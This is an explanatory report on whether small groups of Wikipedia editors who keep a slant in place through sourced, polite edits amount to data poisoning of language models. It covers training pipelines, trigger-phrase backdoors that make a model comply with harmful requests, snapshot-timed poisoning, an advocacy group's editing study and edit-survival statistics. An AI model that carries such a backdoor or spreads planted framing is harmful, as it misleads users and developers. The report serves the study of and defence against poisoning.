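# Persistent framing by small groups of contributors as a data poisoning risk for language models

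## How Wikipedia text becomes training data

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from very large collections of text, and nearly every major collection includes Wikipedia. People who edit an article are therefore also writing some of the material that models learn from, mostly without intending to.

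Some of what Wikipedia contributors write is framing, meaning the choice of words, emphasis, order, sources and omissions that steers how a reader understands a subject, even when each statement is true. For example, one version of an article about a dam might open with the electricity it supplies and mention near the end that its reservoir flooded several villages, while another might open with the villages and cover the electricity later. Both versions could cite a good source for every sentence. Framing is persistent when the same few contributors introduce it and maintain it across articles over months or years. Language models trained on Wikipedia may pick up persistent framing and pass it on to people who never open the article.

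Wikipedia had over 66 million articles in 342 languages as of December 2025, according to the Pew Research Center study *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026). Around 7 million of these are in English, and they contain more than 5 billion words. A few people could not slant all of this text, but the concern is that they could slant the coverage of a single subject, where a handful of articles may hold most of what Wikipedia has.

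### How an article changes

Almost anyone can edit almost any Wikipedia article, and on most pages the change appears immediately. Each time someone saves a change, the software stores a new version of the article, called a revision. Older revisions stay in a public page history, where readers can compare them to see which account added which words.

A revert is an edit that undoes one or more earlier edits. The definition on Wikipedia's help page on reverting includes partial reverts, in which an editor restores one passage to an earlier state and leaves the rest of the page alone. An editor can also revert without the undo button, by deleting the unwanted words by hand. Anyone counting reverts has to decide how many of these less obvious cases to include. A separate rule limits how many times one editor may revert the same page, which pushes disputes onto the talk page, the discussion page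 attached to the article.

Editors settle such disputes by consensus. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, the outcome should depend on the quality of the arguments, weighed against the site's rules, rather than on a majority vote or unanimous agreement. Most edits never reach a discussion, though, because an edit is presumed to have consensus until someone disputes or reverts it, even if no other editor has looked at it.

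The same policy gives some protection to text that has been around for a while. If a discussion about adding, changing or removing material ends without agreement, editors usually keep the version that stood before the proposal. A paragraph that has sat in the dam article for two years thus has an advantage that it lacked on its first day: now the person who wants it gone is the one proposing a change. (Contentious text about living people is an exception. Editors often remove it when they cannot agree.)

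Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to represent the significant published views on a subject fairly and in rough proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. Its verifiability policy requires them to use only material that a reader can check against a reliable publication, such as an academic book or a reputable newspaper.

A well-sourced slant satisfies the second rule and may break the first. A verifiable statement is not guaranteed a place in the article, and the verifiability policy requires the people who want disputed material included to win consensus for it. But once an editor has supplied a source in good faith, anyone who deletes the passage must name a specific problem with it. Undue emphasis qualifies, but it is laborious to demonstrate. An editor can show that a date is wrong by checking the source, but showing that the flooded villages take up too much of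 the article requires a fair idea of everything that reliable authors have written about the dam.

Wikipedia administrators, the volunteers who can block accounts, offer limited help against persistent framing. They deal with conduct, such as repeated reverting, incivility or the abuse of multiple accounts, and do not decide what an article should contain. The consensus policy classes the continuous, aggressive pursuit of an editorial goal as disruptive, but that description is harder to apply to an editor who pursues the goal slowly and politely.

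### How a model learns from text

A developer first assembles a corpus, the collection of text on which the model will train. Wikipedia text enters a corpus most directly through a snapshot, or dump, which is a dated copy of all its articles. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that regular snapshots simplify access for people who train large models and discourage them from scraping the site.

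A Wikipedia snapshot does not change after its date. If an editor reverts a passage the next day, the passage remains in that copy, and developers who train on the copy will include it. Carlini and colleagues studied how short-lived malicious edits could exploit this. Persistent framing does not depend on timing in the same way, because a paragraph that stands for two years is in every snapshot from those two years.

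According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers and data workers then clean and standardise the raw text, and teams often build elaborate filters to reduce harmful content, remove duplicates and improve the representation of different topics and sources. A grammatical, footnoted encyclopedia paragraph is not an obvious target for these steps.

Then the developer runs pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the model predicts every token from the ones before it. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters θ, so as to reduce a quantity called the loss:

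$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave it. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens in the text, whether or not the text is true or balanced. If most passages about the dam move quickly from its name to the flooded villages, giving that continuation a high probability lowers the loss, so the model learns the emphasis in the same way that it learns the dam's height.

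Pretraining is also the key stage in which models develop their core representations of knowledge, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This is a reason to care about what goes into the corpus, but it doesn't establish how much any particular paragraph contributes.

A newly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, using much smaller and more carefully made datasets. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates the process with InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. The developers first trained the pretrained model on examples of ideal answers. They then had people compare answers and used the comparisons to train a second model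 to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

These steps change how the model uses what it has already learned, without removing anything from the corpus. They may well make the model more even-handed on subjects that everyone recognises as contested. They are less likely to help with the dam, because a person who compares two answers about it without knowing its history has no particular reason to mark down the one that leads with the villages.

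Text from Wikipedia can also reach an answer without training. In what Vassilev and colleagues call retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. A chatbot with web search can use the current Wikipedia article in much the same way. An answer that resembles an article is therefore weak evidence about training unless the chatbot had no access to the article when it answered. A slanted article stops affecting answers that rely on retrieval soon after someone corrects the page, but an effect from training lasts as long as people use the model, unless later training removes it.

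### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change what a model does. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) gives the well-known example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft shut it down within a day because hostile users had fed it material that led it to post inflammatory messages. Tay learned this from conversations rather than a corpus, but the principle is the same, since outsiders deliberately supplied bad input for the system to learn from.

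A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In one example from Vassilev and colleagues, the trigger is a word or phrase. A model trained on the poisoned data refuses harmful requests as usual, but complies when a user's message includes the trigger. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or the planted behaviour would appear often and somebody would investigate.

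Much research on poisoning concerns backdoors, and its findings may not apply to persistent framing. A rare trigger phrase appears in almost no other text, so the attacker's examples are nearly all that the model sees of it. The dam is also described in newspaper reports, engineering papers, government documents and travel pages, so slanted sentences are only part of the text about it. Any effect they have should appear whenever anybody asks about the dam. Framing also differs from the crude vandalism that people tend to associate with tampering on Wikipedia, because every sentence of it can be true and sourced.

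### The claim as five premises

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose coalition of volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on fast-food chains, politicians and related subjects. They conclude that these edits measurably shape how language models handle animal welfare. Gnauck is affiliated with the coalition, and the authors disclose ties to animal welfare research organisations. They present the finding as an opportunity for advocates with small budgets, and describe the edits as factual contributions that follow Wikipedia's policies, not adversarial injections.

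If a small group of contributors can influence language models through persistent framing on Wikipedia, an equally patient company or government should be able to do the same. But the experiments by Brazilek and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not what a chatbot tells its users. They did not run their tests on the largest commercial models, and for those they rely on an argument about how much a larger corpus would dilute the effect.

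The general claim is that a few determined contributors can shape how models describe a subject with sourced, polite edits that are never removed. This claim depends on five premises.

1. **The edits last.** Researchers speak of edit survival: how long, or through how many revisions, added text stays in an article. The text has to survive at least until someone makes the copy that goes into a corpus. It can disappear without any quarrel, for example when a later editor shortens the section.
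2. **Nobody identifies the edits as manipulation and removes them.** Wikipedia's editors might do so, perhaps after discovering that several like-minded accounts are sockpuppets, extra accounts run by someone who hides that they are theirs. A developer might also do so while filtering the corpus.
3. **The edits enter the corpus with enough weight.** This depends partly on the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a page ends up in the final training corpus. It also depends on the on-topic share, the fraction of the corpus's text about one subject that carries the framing. A paragraph can be a vanishing part of the whole corpus and still a large part of what it contains about an obscure dam.
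4. **That amount of text changes what the model says, and post-training does not erase the change.** A shift in the probabilities of a pretrained model is not enough if the finished assistant gives the same answers as before.
5. **Researchers can tie the effect to those edits.** They can attempt this with data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much a training document contributed to a model's output, or by training comparable models with and without the text.

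Harm requires the first four premises to be true together, and proving harm requires the fifth as well. Even if each of the four is plausible, the combination is less so. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented figure, for illustration), the probability of all four being true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The premises can also be partly true. Half of a group's edits may survive, and a developer may keep only some of the affected articles, so only part of what the group wrote reaches the model.

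The first two premises overlap because text that nobody suspects tends to stay. But if editors discover a campaign after three years and clean up every article, the second premise fails for later snapshots while still holding for earlier ones. The cleanup does not change models already trained on the earlier snapshots.

The fifth premise can be false even if the other four are true. Wikipedia's rules require a sourced edit to repeat something already published, and the original publication may be in the corpus too. Brazilek and colleagues point out that the corporate pledges and criticisms in their case also appear in news coverage, trade publications and press releases. They argue that this makes a lasting effect more likely, because the other texts reinforce the edits. But it also makes the effect harder to attribute to the edits, because a model might have formed the same association between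 a restaurant chain and its treatment of hens even if nobody had edited Wikipedia.

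## When slanted editing counts as poisoning

Every encyclopedia article has some framing, because somebody has to decide which facts come first and which to leave out. Framing is persistent only when the same few contributors maintain it across articles, whether by restoring their wording when others change it or by adding similar material elsewhere. This definition does not require false sentences, payment, secrecy or unfair framing, so it also covers a few people who patiently make a set of slanted articles more balanced.

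Vandalism, such as replacing a page with insults, is meant to do damage, and most readers recognise it immediately. A hoax relies on something invented, so an editor can expose it by checking the source, but that check does not catch slanted editing made up of true sentences.

Other kinds of slanted editing overlap with persistent framing. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline defines undisclosed paid editing as editing for pay without declaring the employer, the client and any other relevant affiliation. A firm that does this for years across a client's articles may well be practising persistent framing, whereas secretly correcting a single date only breaks the disclosure rule. Ordinary bias usually doesn't come from a small group. If newspapers mention a country only when it has an election or a flood, hundreds of editors will independently reproduce that emphasis. Open advocates declare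 what they want, which makes their work easier to check, but they can still frame a subject persistently.

### One company, five framings

Suppose Tarnbeck, a fictional maker of electric kettles, has a short Wikipedia article. The company has sold kettles since 1962 and employs 900 people. In 2019 it closed a factory, and 240 people lost their jobs. In 2021 it recalled 30,000 kettles because a switch could overheat. It replaced them for free, and the fault injured nobody. An editor who dislikes Tarnbeck could slant the article against the company in at least five ways without writing a false or unsourced sentence.

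1. *Choice of term.* The regulator's notice mentions a "fire risk" and the company's mentions a "faulty switch". The editor always writes "fire risk".
2. *Placement in the opening.* The article now begins: "Tarnbeck is a kettle manufacturer that recalled 30,000 products in 2021." Sixty years of history come later.
3. *Selection of sources.* For the factory closure, the editor cites a local newspaper that interviewed the workers and ignores a trade journal that examined the company's losses. Both are reliable.
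4. *Omission.* The editor leaves out the free replacements and the absence of injuries.
5. *Repetition.* The editor adds the same sentence about the recall to the articles on the founder, the town, electric kettles and product safety.

A careful reader of the Tarnbeck article could notice the odd opening, but she would have to compare five articles to notice the repetition, and few people do that. A model trains on all five unless a filter removes some of them.

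The editor's natural defence is that every sentence is true. According to Wikipedia's NPOV ("neutral point of view") dispute page, the vast majority of neutrality disputes arise because one side mistakenly thinks that an article must be neutral if its claims are factual.

### Three definitions of poisoning

Whether slanted editing counts as data poisoning depends on the definition. Researchers usually define poisoning by intent. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an adversary who intentionally manipulates training data to disrupt a model's decisions and outputs. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker closer to the Tarnbeck editor, one who wants a future model to give its users particular claims, narratives or recommendations. The glossary entry *data poisoning* from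 NIST, the US standards institute, is worded more loosely and refers to an adversary who controls part of the training data. Anyone who edits Wikipedia controls a little of that data, so under NIST's wording, whether slanted editing is poisoning depends on whether the editor counts as an adversary.

Another possible test is deception, by which edits would be poison if the people behind them hide who they are, who pays them or that they are working together. Under a definition based on effect, edits would be poison if they leave the corpus's text about a subject further from a fair summary of the reliable sources than before, regardless of who made them or why.

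The table applies each definition to four hard cases.

| Case | Intent to change a model | Deception about who is editing | Effect compared with a fair summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert writes most of a niche article | Not poisoning, unless she has models in mind | Poisoning only if she hides a relevant tie | Poisoning if her own view crowds out others |
| Volunteers add sourced animal welfare sections | Poisoning if they want to influence models | Poisoning if they hide their coordination | Poisoning if the sections outweigh the coverage in the sources |
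| A public relations firm edits for a client | Poisoning only if the firm or client has models in mind | Poisoning if the firm hides the client | Poisoning if the text favours the client |
| A group corrects an existing slant | Poisoning if it wants models to improve | Poisoning if it hides its coordination | Not poisoning |

Defining poisoning by intent gives odd results because two people can add the same sentence for different reasons. One volunteer might add a sourced sentence about battery cages to a supermarket's article so that shoppers will read it. Another might add a similar sentence to influence models, after reading Brazilek and colleagues' suggestion that several hundred well-placed edits would strengthen that influence. Under this definition, only the second volunteer has poisoned the data, even though a model learns the same thing from both sentences.

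A definition based on intent can also be too lenient. The Signpost (2020), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia editors, quoted a firm's boast that it could "bend the lines without breaking them" to promote a client's agenda. ChatGPT did not exist in 2020, so the firm was presumably trying to influence human readers. The definition would not count the firm's work as poisoning, even if the text later went into every major training corpus.

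Adding malice to the definition does not help much. In algorithmic collective action, people coordinate the data they produce to steer a model. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) presents this as a grassroots effort by users. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) acknowledges that the technique is closely related to poisoning, but separates the two on the grounds that poisoning is malicious while collective action often has constructive aims. But most people who slant an article think their aims are constructive, so the distinction is likely to depend on whether the person drawing it approves of the cause.

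Deception is easier to condemn, but a test based on it judges the contributors rather than the text. Under that test, a firm that hid its client would be poisoning even if its article were scrupulously fair, but a group could fill forty articles with one point of view without poisoning, as long as it announced its campaign. Wikipedia also lets people edit under pseudonyms, so some concealment is normal. An expert who writes most of the article on a rare moss under a pseudonym has not misled anyone in a way that matters, unless she has a conflict of interest, such as owning a company that sells the moss.

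A definition by effect handles the open campaign and the corrective group better, but its drawback is that it counts unintentional bias as poisoning. If the moss expert favours her own side of a classification dispute without noticing, she has poisoned the corpus under this definition, and so has every other editor with an unnoticed bias.

It seems best to keep the word "poisoning" for edits that someone makes in order to change a model, since the word ordinarily implies an attacker and most of the literature uses it that way. Under this definition, persistent framing can do harm without being poisoning, and an edit can count as poisoning even if it does no harm. A developer who wants to know whether a model will give slanted answers should therefore care about the effect of edits, because an editor's motive doesn't change how the text affects training.

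### Wikipedia's own tests

Wikipedia's editors have older tests for such cases, developed to protect human readers and fair discussion. The main test of content is due weight, the part of the neutrality policy that requires proportionate coverage. An article can give something undue weight through too much detail, too much text, prominent placement or suggestive juxtaposition. This test covers most of what happened to Tarnbeck. It works less well on repetition, because editors judge weight one article at a time, and a sentence about the recall may be defensible in each of five articles.

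The usual remedy is also slow. Editors should generally rewrite sourced material that seems biased, or balance it with other sources, rather than delete it for that reason alone. Britta Gustafson, a long-standing Wikipedia editor, defends the system in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). In her experience, disputes over how much weight something deserves push people to find more and better sources, which improves the article. But she says moderately popular articles don't consistently get this attention, and she routinely fixes ones that flatter their subjects.

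Under the conflict-of-interest guideline, as it stood in 2024, a conflict arises from an editor's outside roles and relationships. Beliefs and desires may also lead to biased editing, but they don't count as a conflict. An employee of a burger chain has a conflict when editing the article on the chain, but a vegetarian doesn't have one just for being vegetarian. Experts are welcome and may cite their own publications in moderation. Paid editors must disclose who is paying them, and the guideline strongly discourages them from editing affected articles directly, though they can propose changes on the talk page. Volunteers who review these proposals should search for independent sources themselves, make sure that nothing important is missing, and look for needless detail that obscures negative information. Such a review would probably catch the omissions in the Tarnbeck article, but it doesn't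 happen if the editor never declares a conflict.

Under the guideline, people who edit articles while involved with campaigns in the same area may also have a conflict of interest, because what insiders see as spreading the word can look like propaganda to outsiders.

Two further rules deal with recruitment. One forbids canvassing, which here means selectively inviting people to a discussion because they will take one's side. The other forbids meatpuppetry, which means bringing in real people to do what a sockpuppeteer does with extra accounts. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy prohibits recruiting people, on the site or elsewhere, to create accounts or edit anonymously to influence decisions. It also lets editors treat closely connected users as one user if they edit with the same objectives. Such users should disclose the connection when they work on the same articles or support each other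 in a dispute, or avoid editing in the same areas.

In June 2026 editors banned Larry Sanger, one of Wikipedia's founders, indefinitely under the canvassing rule. 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* that they did so after deciding he had called on followers elsewhere to influence the site's content. Gustafson argues that Sanger's draft of a project on "intellectual diversity" broke no rule, whereas the outside recruitment both selected the participants and escaped the oversight of other editors. Sanger writes in the Washington Examiner's *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show* (2026) that a small clique of anonymous administrators shut him out for attempting reform. The rule has also drawn non-political criticism. Willison (2008), a software developer, thought it seemed designed to discourage subject experts in favour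 of people who specialise in Wikipedia's procedures.

### The dispute over the animal welfare edits

Brazilek and colleagues say that the Pro-Animal Wikipedians follow the rules, though they also write that the edits "deliberately foreground animal welfare". A forum post summarising the study, *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, drew objections. One commenter was wary of pushing any deliberate agenda on Wikipedia and expected its administrators and regular contributors to react badly. Another accepted the reasoning but thought the practice was morally wrong unless one believes that the end justifies the means. This commenter added that if contentious articles carry extra weight in training, models will lean towards the views of whoever edited last before the developer copied the articles.

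Elsewhere online, readers argued about Wikipedia's rules. One objected that Wikipedia exists to describe subjects neutrally, not to serve as a propaganda tool. Another thought strategic editing was probably fine in itself, but that a group that set out to influence decisions would break the ban on meatpuppetry. A third replied that the ban covers bringing new editors into a dispute to shout down the other side or sway a vote, not inviting people to work on a topic together. Defenders of the project also pointed out that the volunteers cite trustworthy sources rather than their own opinions, and argued that an article about a farm certification scheme is more representative if it includes documented abuse on certified farms.

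The defenders have the better argument about meatpuppetry. The group made 125 edits across 115 pages, about one per page, and such edits need not involve any collective decision. If the volunteers began to support each other on talk pages, the rule about closely connected users would apply.

Whether the volunteers have a conflict of interest is harder to settle. They have organised around a cause and edit articles that bear on it, which is close to what the campaigning clause describes. Brazilek and colleagues do not say whether the volunteers told other editors about the coalition. The paper reports that the edits survived standard editorial review, but a Wikipedia edit can survive because nobody looked at it.

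Even well-sourced material can be given too much weight in an article. According to Brazilek and colleagues, the group wrote most of the content in some of the articles. That would be unremarkable in an article about an animal welfare committee but hard to justify in one about a restaurant chain. Judging whether the weight was appropriate would require comparing each article with the sources on its subject, which neither the critics nor the defenders did.

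### Measuring a shift without a neutral baseline

Due weight and the definition of poisoning by its effect both assume that a fair summary exists. One objection is that none does, because people who disagree about a subject will also disagree about which sources to count and how much weight to give them. The original statement of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy partly supports this objection. It called for text that supporters and opponents could both accept, but said that complete agreement is impossible.

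A small calculation shows how much can depend on the choice of sources. Let $w_i$ be the share of the text about Tarnbeck that deals with aspect $i$, and let $r_i$ be that aspect's share of the coverage in reliable sources. A simple measure of the distance between them is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |w_i - r_i|$$

which is 0 when the shares match and 1 when the text covers only what the sources ignore. Count the recall as one aspect and everything else as another, and suppose that the edits raise the recall's share of the text from 5 to 40 percent. If the recall takes up 10 percent of the reliable coverage, $D$ rises from 0.05 to 0.30, and the edits are poison. Now suppose that another editor includes consumer safety magazines among the sources and arrives at 35 percent. $D$ falls from 0.30 to 0.05, and the same edits are a correction.

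On either count, though, the edits moved the recall's share by 35 percentage points, and anyone can measure that shift without deciding what is fair. Researchers can measure shifts in a model's preferences in the same way. Graf and colleagues use pairs of completions that are identical except that the names of two competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus, are swapped. They record how often the model gives a higher probability to the version that favours the attacker's choice. If a model trained without the added text scores 50 percent and an otherwise identical model trained with it scores 65 percent (invented figures), the text moved the preference by 15 percentage points.

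A commenter on *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia* proposed a comparable test for Wikipedia itself. Researchers would take claims that appear on Wikipedia and claims that do not, match them for how likely they are to be true and how often they appear elsewhere, and then compare how models treat the two sets.

Measuring a shift shows whether somebody changed the text or the model, but not whether the change was for the worse. Zlochin's *Knowledge Poisoning at Scale*, a partisan commentary, counts keywords in Wikipedia's article on Zionism before and after October 2023. By this count, language about colonialism roughly tripled and language about antisemitism and persecution fell by half. Zlochin calls the result "knowledge poisoning" but compares neither version with the scholarly literature, so we cannot tell from the counts which one was fairer. The earlier version had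 been stable for years, but that is weak evidence of fairness because Wikipedia's consensus rules protect existing text.

Even without an exact baseline, some versions are less defensible than others. Two people who disagree about whether the recall deserves 10 or 35 percent of the text about Tarnbeck can still agree that 90 percent is too much. One practical check would be to ask several people with different views to summarise the same sources and see whether the article falls outside the range of their summaries. This would expose a gross slant but miss most subtle ones, which patient contributors are more likely to produce.

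## How long edits last, and whose edits last

The first premise is that the edits last. For about two decades, researchers have studied how long Wikipedia text lasts, usually to find out who writes the encyclopedia and how well its editors repair it. They measure this in four main ways, which can give different results for the same sentence.

### One sentence through four revisions

Suppose the article about the dam contains a single sentence, and four editors save a version of it.

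| Revision | Editor | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | The reservoir drowned ancient farming villages. |
| 2 | Ben | The reservoir drowned farming villages. |
| 3 | Cleo | The reservoir drowned ancient farming villages. |
| 4 | Dan | The reservoir covered ancient farming villages. |

The simplest measure is the identity revert, an edit that returns a page to exactly an earlier revision. Software can find these quickly by comparing a short fingerprint of each version. Revision 3 is identical to revision 1, so Ben's edit counts as reverted. Dan removed the word that conveyed most of Ana's framing, but his edit matches no earlier version, so by this measure nobody reverted her.

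To measure token persistence, researchers track each word from the revision where it first appeared. Five of Ana's six words are still on the page after revision 4. A good tracking program counts "ancient" in revision 3 as Ana's word restored, rather than as a new word from Cleo.

Persistent word views weight an author's surviving words by how often people load the page. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) credits an author with one view for each of their words on the page every time someone loads it, leaving out very common words such as "the". If 100 people read the page after each revision, Ana earns 400 views each for "reservoir", "farming" and "villages" and 300 each for "drowned" and "ancient", or 1,800 in total. Dan earns 100 for "covered". Cleo earns nothing, because she only restored what Ana had written.

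Survival analysis, which comes from fields such as medicine and engineering, deals with the time $T$ until some event happens. Here the subject is a sentence, and two functions describe its prospects:

$$S(t) = P(T > t), \qquad h(t) = -\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)}$$

The survival function $S(t)$ is the probability that a sentence lasts longer than $t$. The hazard $h(t)$ is the rate at which sentences that have lasted until $t$ are removed. If the hazard is a constant 0.1 per year, then $S(t) = e^{-0.1t}$, and about 82 percent of sentences last two years. Many sentences are still on the page when a study ends. Researchers call these sentences censored, and instead of discarding them, they use the fact that each one lasted at least until then.

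How long a sentence appears to last depends on which changes researchers count as events. Zhang (2025), in *Decoding revision mechanisms in Wikipedia*, counts any revision of a sentence, even a corrected comma, so Ana's sentence went through three events. Joubert (2026), in *WPTokens*, a dataset on French Wikipedia, counts only deletion, and treats a reworded sentence as the same one if roughly half of its characters still match. By that standard, Ana's sentence survived all three revisions. In Joubert's toy example, one contributor changes "a political principle" to "a political ideology" in a sentence defining nationalism, and the sentence counts as surviving. Even a complete change of framing might not count as an event under Joubert's definition.

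### How much text survives

Editors rarely revert experienced contributors. Tran, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, randomly sampled edits made to English Wikipedia articles between 2007 and 2013. Other editors reverted 5.5 percent of edits from accounts that had edited before, compared with 30.3 percent of edits from people without an account and 35.2 percent of first edits from new accounts.

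These figures leave out much partial undoing. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) tracked every token (word, punctuation mark or piece of page markup) added to 5.3 million English articles by October 2016, about 13.5 billion in all. Only 8.9 percent of revisions were identity reverts, but 14.8 percent completely undid another revision and 50.7 percent undid part of one. Most of the partial reverts were small. An addition can therefore go for years without being fully reverted and still be removed a few words at a time.

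At the end of the period, 57 percent of the tokens (7.7 billion of the 13.5 billion) were still in the articles. Much of the loss happens early. Flöck and colleagues treat text that survives for 48 hours as accepted by other editors, because it is very unlikely to be deleted after that. The share of new text that passed this test fell until 2007, then steadied and began to recover. In the thousand articles with the most revisions, it fell further and did not recover to the same level.

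Joubert found a similar proportion in French Wikipedia, where 60.6 percent of the 64.7 million sentences ever recorded were still present in April 2026. This figure excludes revisions that other contributors reverted (5.3 percent of all revisions) and the revisions that reverted them, which together make up 9.0 percent of the total. A vandal's sentence removed after a minute therefore does not count as a loss, although it would in the English data. The French figure is also higher because Joubert counted some reworded sentences as still present.

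Both percentages mix text from the early 2000s with text from the final week, so neither is the chance that a new sentence will last for a given time. They still make the first premise plausible for ordinary edits. If an addition from a contributor with an established account survives its first two days, much of it will probably stay for years, though the wording may change.

### Who wrote the surviving text

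A small minority of editors wrote most of what people read on Wikipedia in its early years. Priedhorsky and colleagues analysed 58 million edits made by 4.2 million editors between September 2002 and October 2006. The 10 percent of editors who made the most edits accounted for 86 percent of persistent word views, which count how often the words an editor added were viewed. The top 0.1 percent, about 4,200 people, accounted for 44 percent, and their share was growing. Wikipedia kept no logs of how many people read each article in those years, so the researchers estimated readership from a sample of server requests in 2007, assuming that the relative popularity of articles had been fairly stable.

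A decade later, Flöck and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. In most months since 2007, registered users added over 80 percent of the text that survived for 48 hours. Flöck and colleagues also report that a small group of these users produced the vast majority of lasting content, but they give no figure.

These figures describe the whole site, and prolific editors spread their work widely, so the figures don't show that a few people control what Wikipedia says. In the 2007 study, the person with the most persistent word views had edited 18,000 articles and accounted for only 0.5 percent of the total. Persistent framing requires a different kind of concentration, in which a few people write much of the coverage of one subject.

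Zhang's study found that members of a volunteer project on climate change were 0.2 percent of the editors who worked on the articles in its dataset but made about 8 percent of the edits. That share is disproportionate but still small. However, climate change attracts an unusual amount of attention, and a few people could easily make up the majority of contributors to an article about a less prominent subject, such as a minor dam. Concentration is also poor evidence of manipulation because it is so common on Wikipedia, where often only one or two people want to write a given article.

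### What makes a sentence more likely to change

Zhang followed 76,525 sentences in 537 English articles related to climate change through 140,593 revisions by 48,643 editors. Zhang reports hazard ratios, which compare the rate of revision in one group with that in a reference group. A ratio of 1.2 means the rate is 20 percent higher, other things being equal.

Compared with text from ordinary registered editors, text from unregistered editors had a hazard ratio of 1.65. For editors whom Wikipedia later blocked, the ratio was 1.32. For administrators and others with special rights, it was 0.94. If the ratio $r$ stays constant over time, these numbers translate into survival as follows:

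$$S_{\text{group}}(t) = S_{\text{reference}}(t)^{\,r}$$

Over a period in which half of the sentences by ordinary registered editors remain unrevised, about 32 percent of sentences by unregistered editors would remain unrevised, and about 52 percent of sentences by editors with special rights. Having an account in good standing therefore makes a considerable difference, but gaining special rights adds almost nothing.

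Fighting over a sentence makes it less stable. When two editors took turns revising a sentence, the hazard ratio for their text was 1.39 compared with text from someone new to the sentence. When an editor extended their own previous revision, the ratio was 0.93. Persistent framing that depends on repeatedly restoring the same words is therefore likely to attract further changes, whereas similar additions to many quiet pages may not. Sentences also become more stable as people revise them. Each earlier revision was associated with a hazard about 2 percent lower, or roughly 19 percent lower after ten revisions.

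These results have two weaknesses for this report. The event includes improvements as well as removals, so a high hazard doesn't always mean that other editors rejected the text. Zhang also recorded each editor's status as it stood on the day of data collection in December 2021, so the "blocked" group contains people Wikipedia had caught doing something wrong by then, and a patient contributor who never gave cause for a block would count as an ordinary editor.

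### Vandalism, hoaxes and retracted papers

Defenders of Wikipedia often point out that vandalism disappears within minutes, and there is good evidence for this. In a 2004 study cited by Priedhorsky and colleagues, Viégas and colleagues found that editors repaired deletions of nearly all of an article's text in a median time of 2.8 minutes. Priedhorsky and colleagues identified about 2.1 million incidents of damage and estimated that editors repaired 42 percent of them before a single reader would have seen the page. Only 0.75 percent of the incidents lasted beyond 1,000 views.

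But we can learn little about framing from this result because of how they found the incidents. They searched for identity reverts that were made within 15 revisions of the damage and whose comments suggested the repair of vandalism, or that came from anti-vandalism tools. An edit could therefore enter the data only if somebody had noticed it and objected. They also decided that "clearly one-sided" text is better described as disputed content than as damage, so their count of damage would have left out persistent framing however common it was on Wikipedia.

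Even obvious damage can last if no editor sees it. In 2006 somebody deleted all the text of the article "Message", and it stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people read an article and how often they edit it, so having many readers does not guarantee that an article is being checked.

Hoaxes are closer to persistent framing because their authors want them to pass for normal articles. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 articles that Wikipedia editors had deleted as hoaxes. Editors flagged 90 percent of them within an hour of the routine check on new pages and 92 percent within a day, but about one in a hundred lasted more than a year. An article on the invented "Bicholim conflict" held Wikipedia's "good article" status for five years.

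A hoax that has survived until $t$ has a chance of $S(t+d)/S(t)$ of lasting a further period $d$. This chance rose steeply with the hoax's age, whereas under a constant hazard it would have stayed the same. A new hoax had about a 1 percent chance of lasting a year, but one that had survived its first day had an 18 percent chance of lasting at least another year, and the chance kept rising after that.

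There are two possible reasons for this. Editors may trust text more once it has been there for a while, and Wikipedia's consensus rules give them some reason to. Or age may make no difference to any individual hoax, and the pattern may appear because editors quickly remove the clumsy ones, leaving the well-made ones that would have lasted anyway. Both effects would favour careful framing, which starts out looking like a normal contribution.

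Kumar and colleagues could study only hoaxes that somebody had discovered, so the true proportion of long-lived ones may be higher. Wikipedia has no way to tag a single false fact in a mostly correct page, so they also left out false statements in genuine articles, where most persistent framing would be.

Wikipedia editors can be slow to correct citations of retracted papers, even though retractions are public. A journal retracts a paper by formally withdrawing it, usually because of error or misconduct. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) traced 762 citations of such papers that gave readers no warning in the text. They measured the time from when a paper was both retracted and cited until an editor removed the citation or added a visible warning. The median was 1,344 days, or about three years and eight months. When the study ended in October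 2024, 278 of the citations were still uncorrected.

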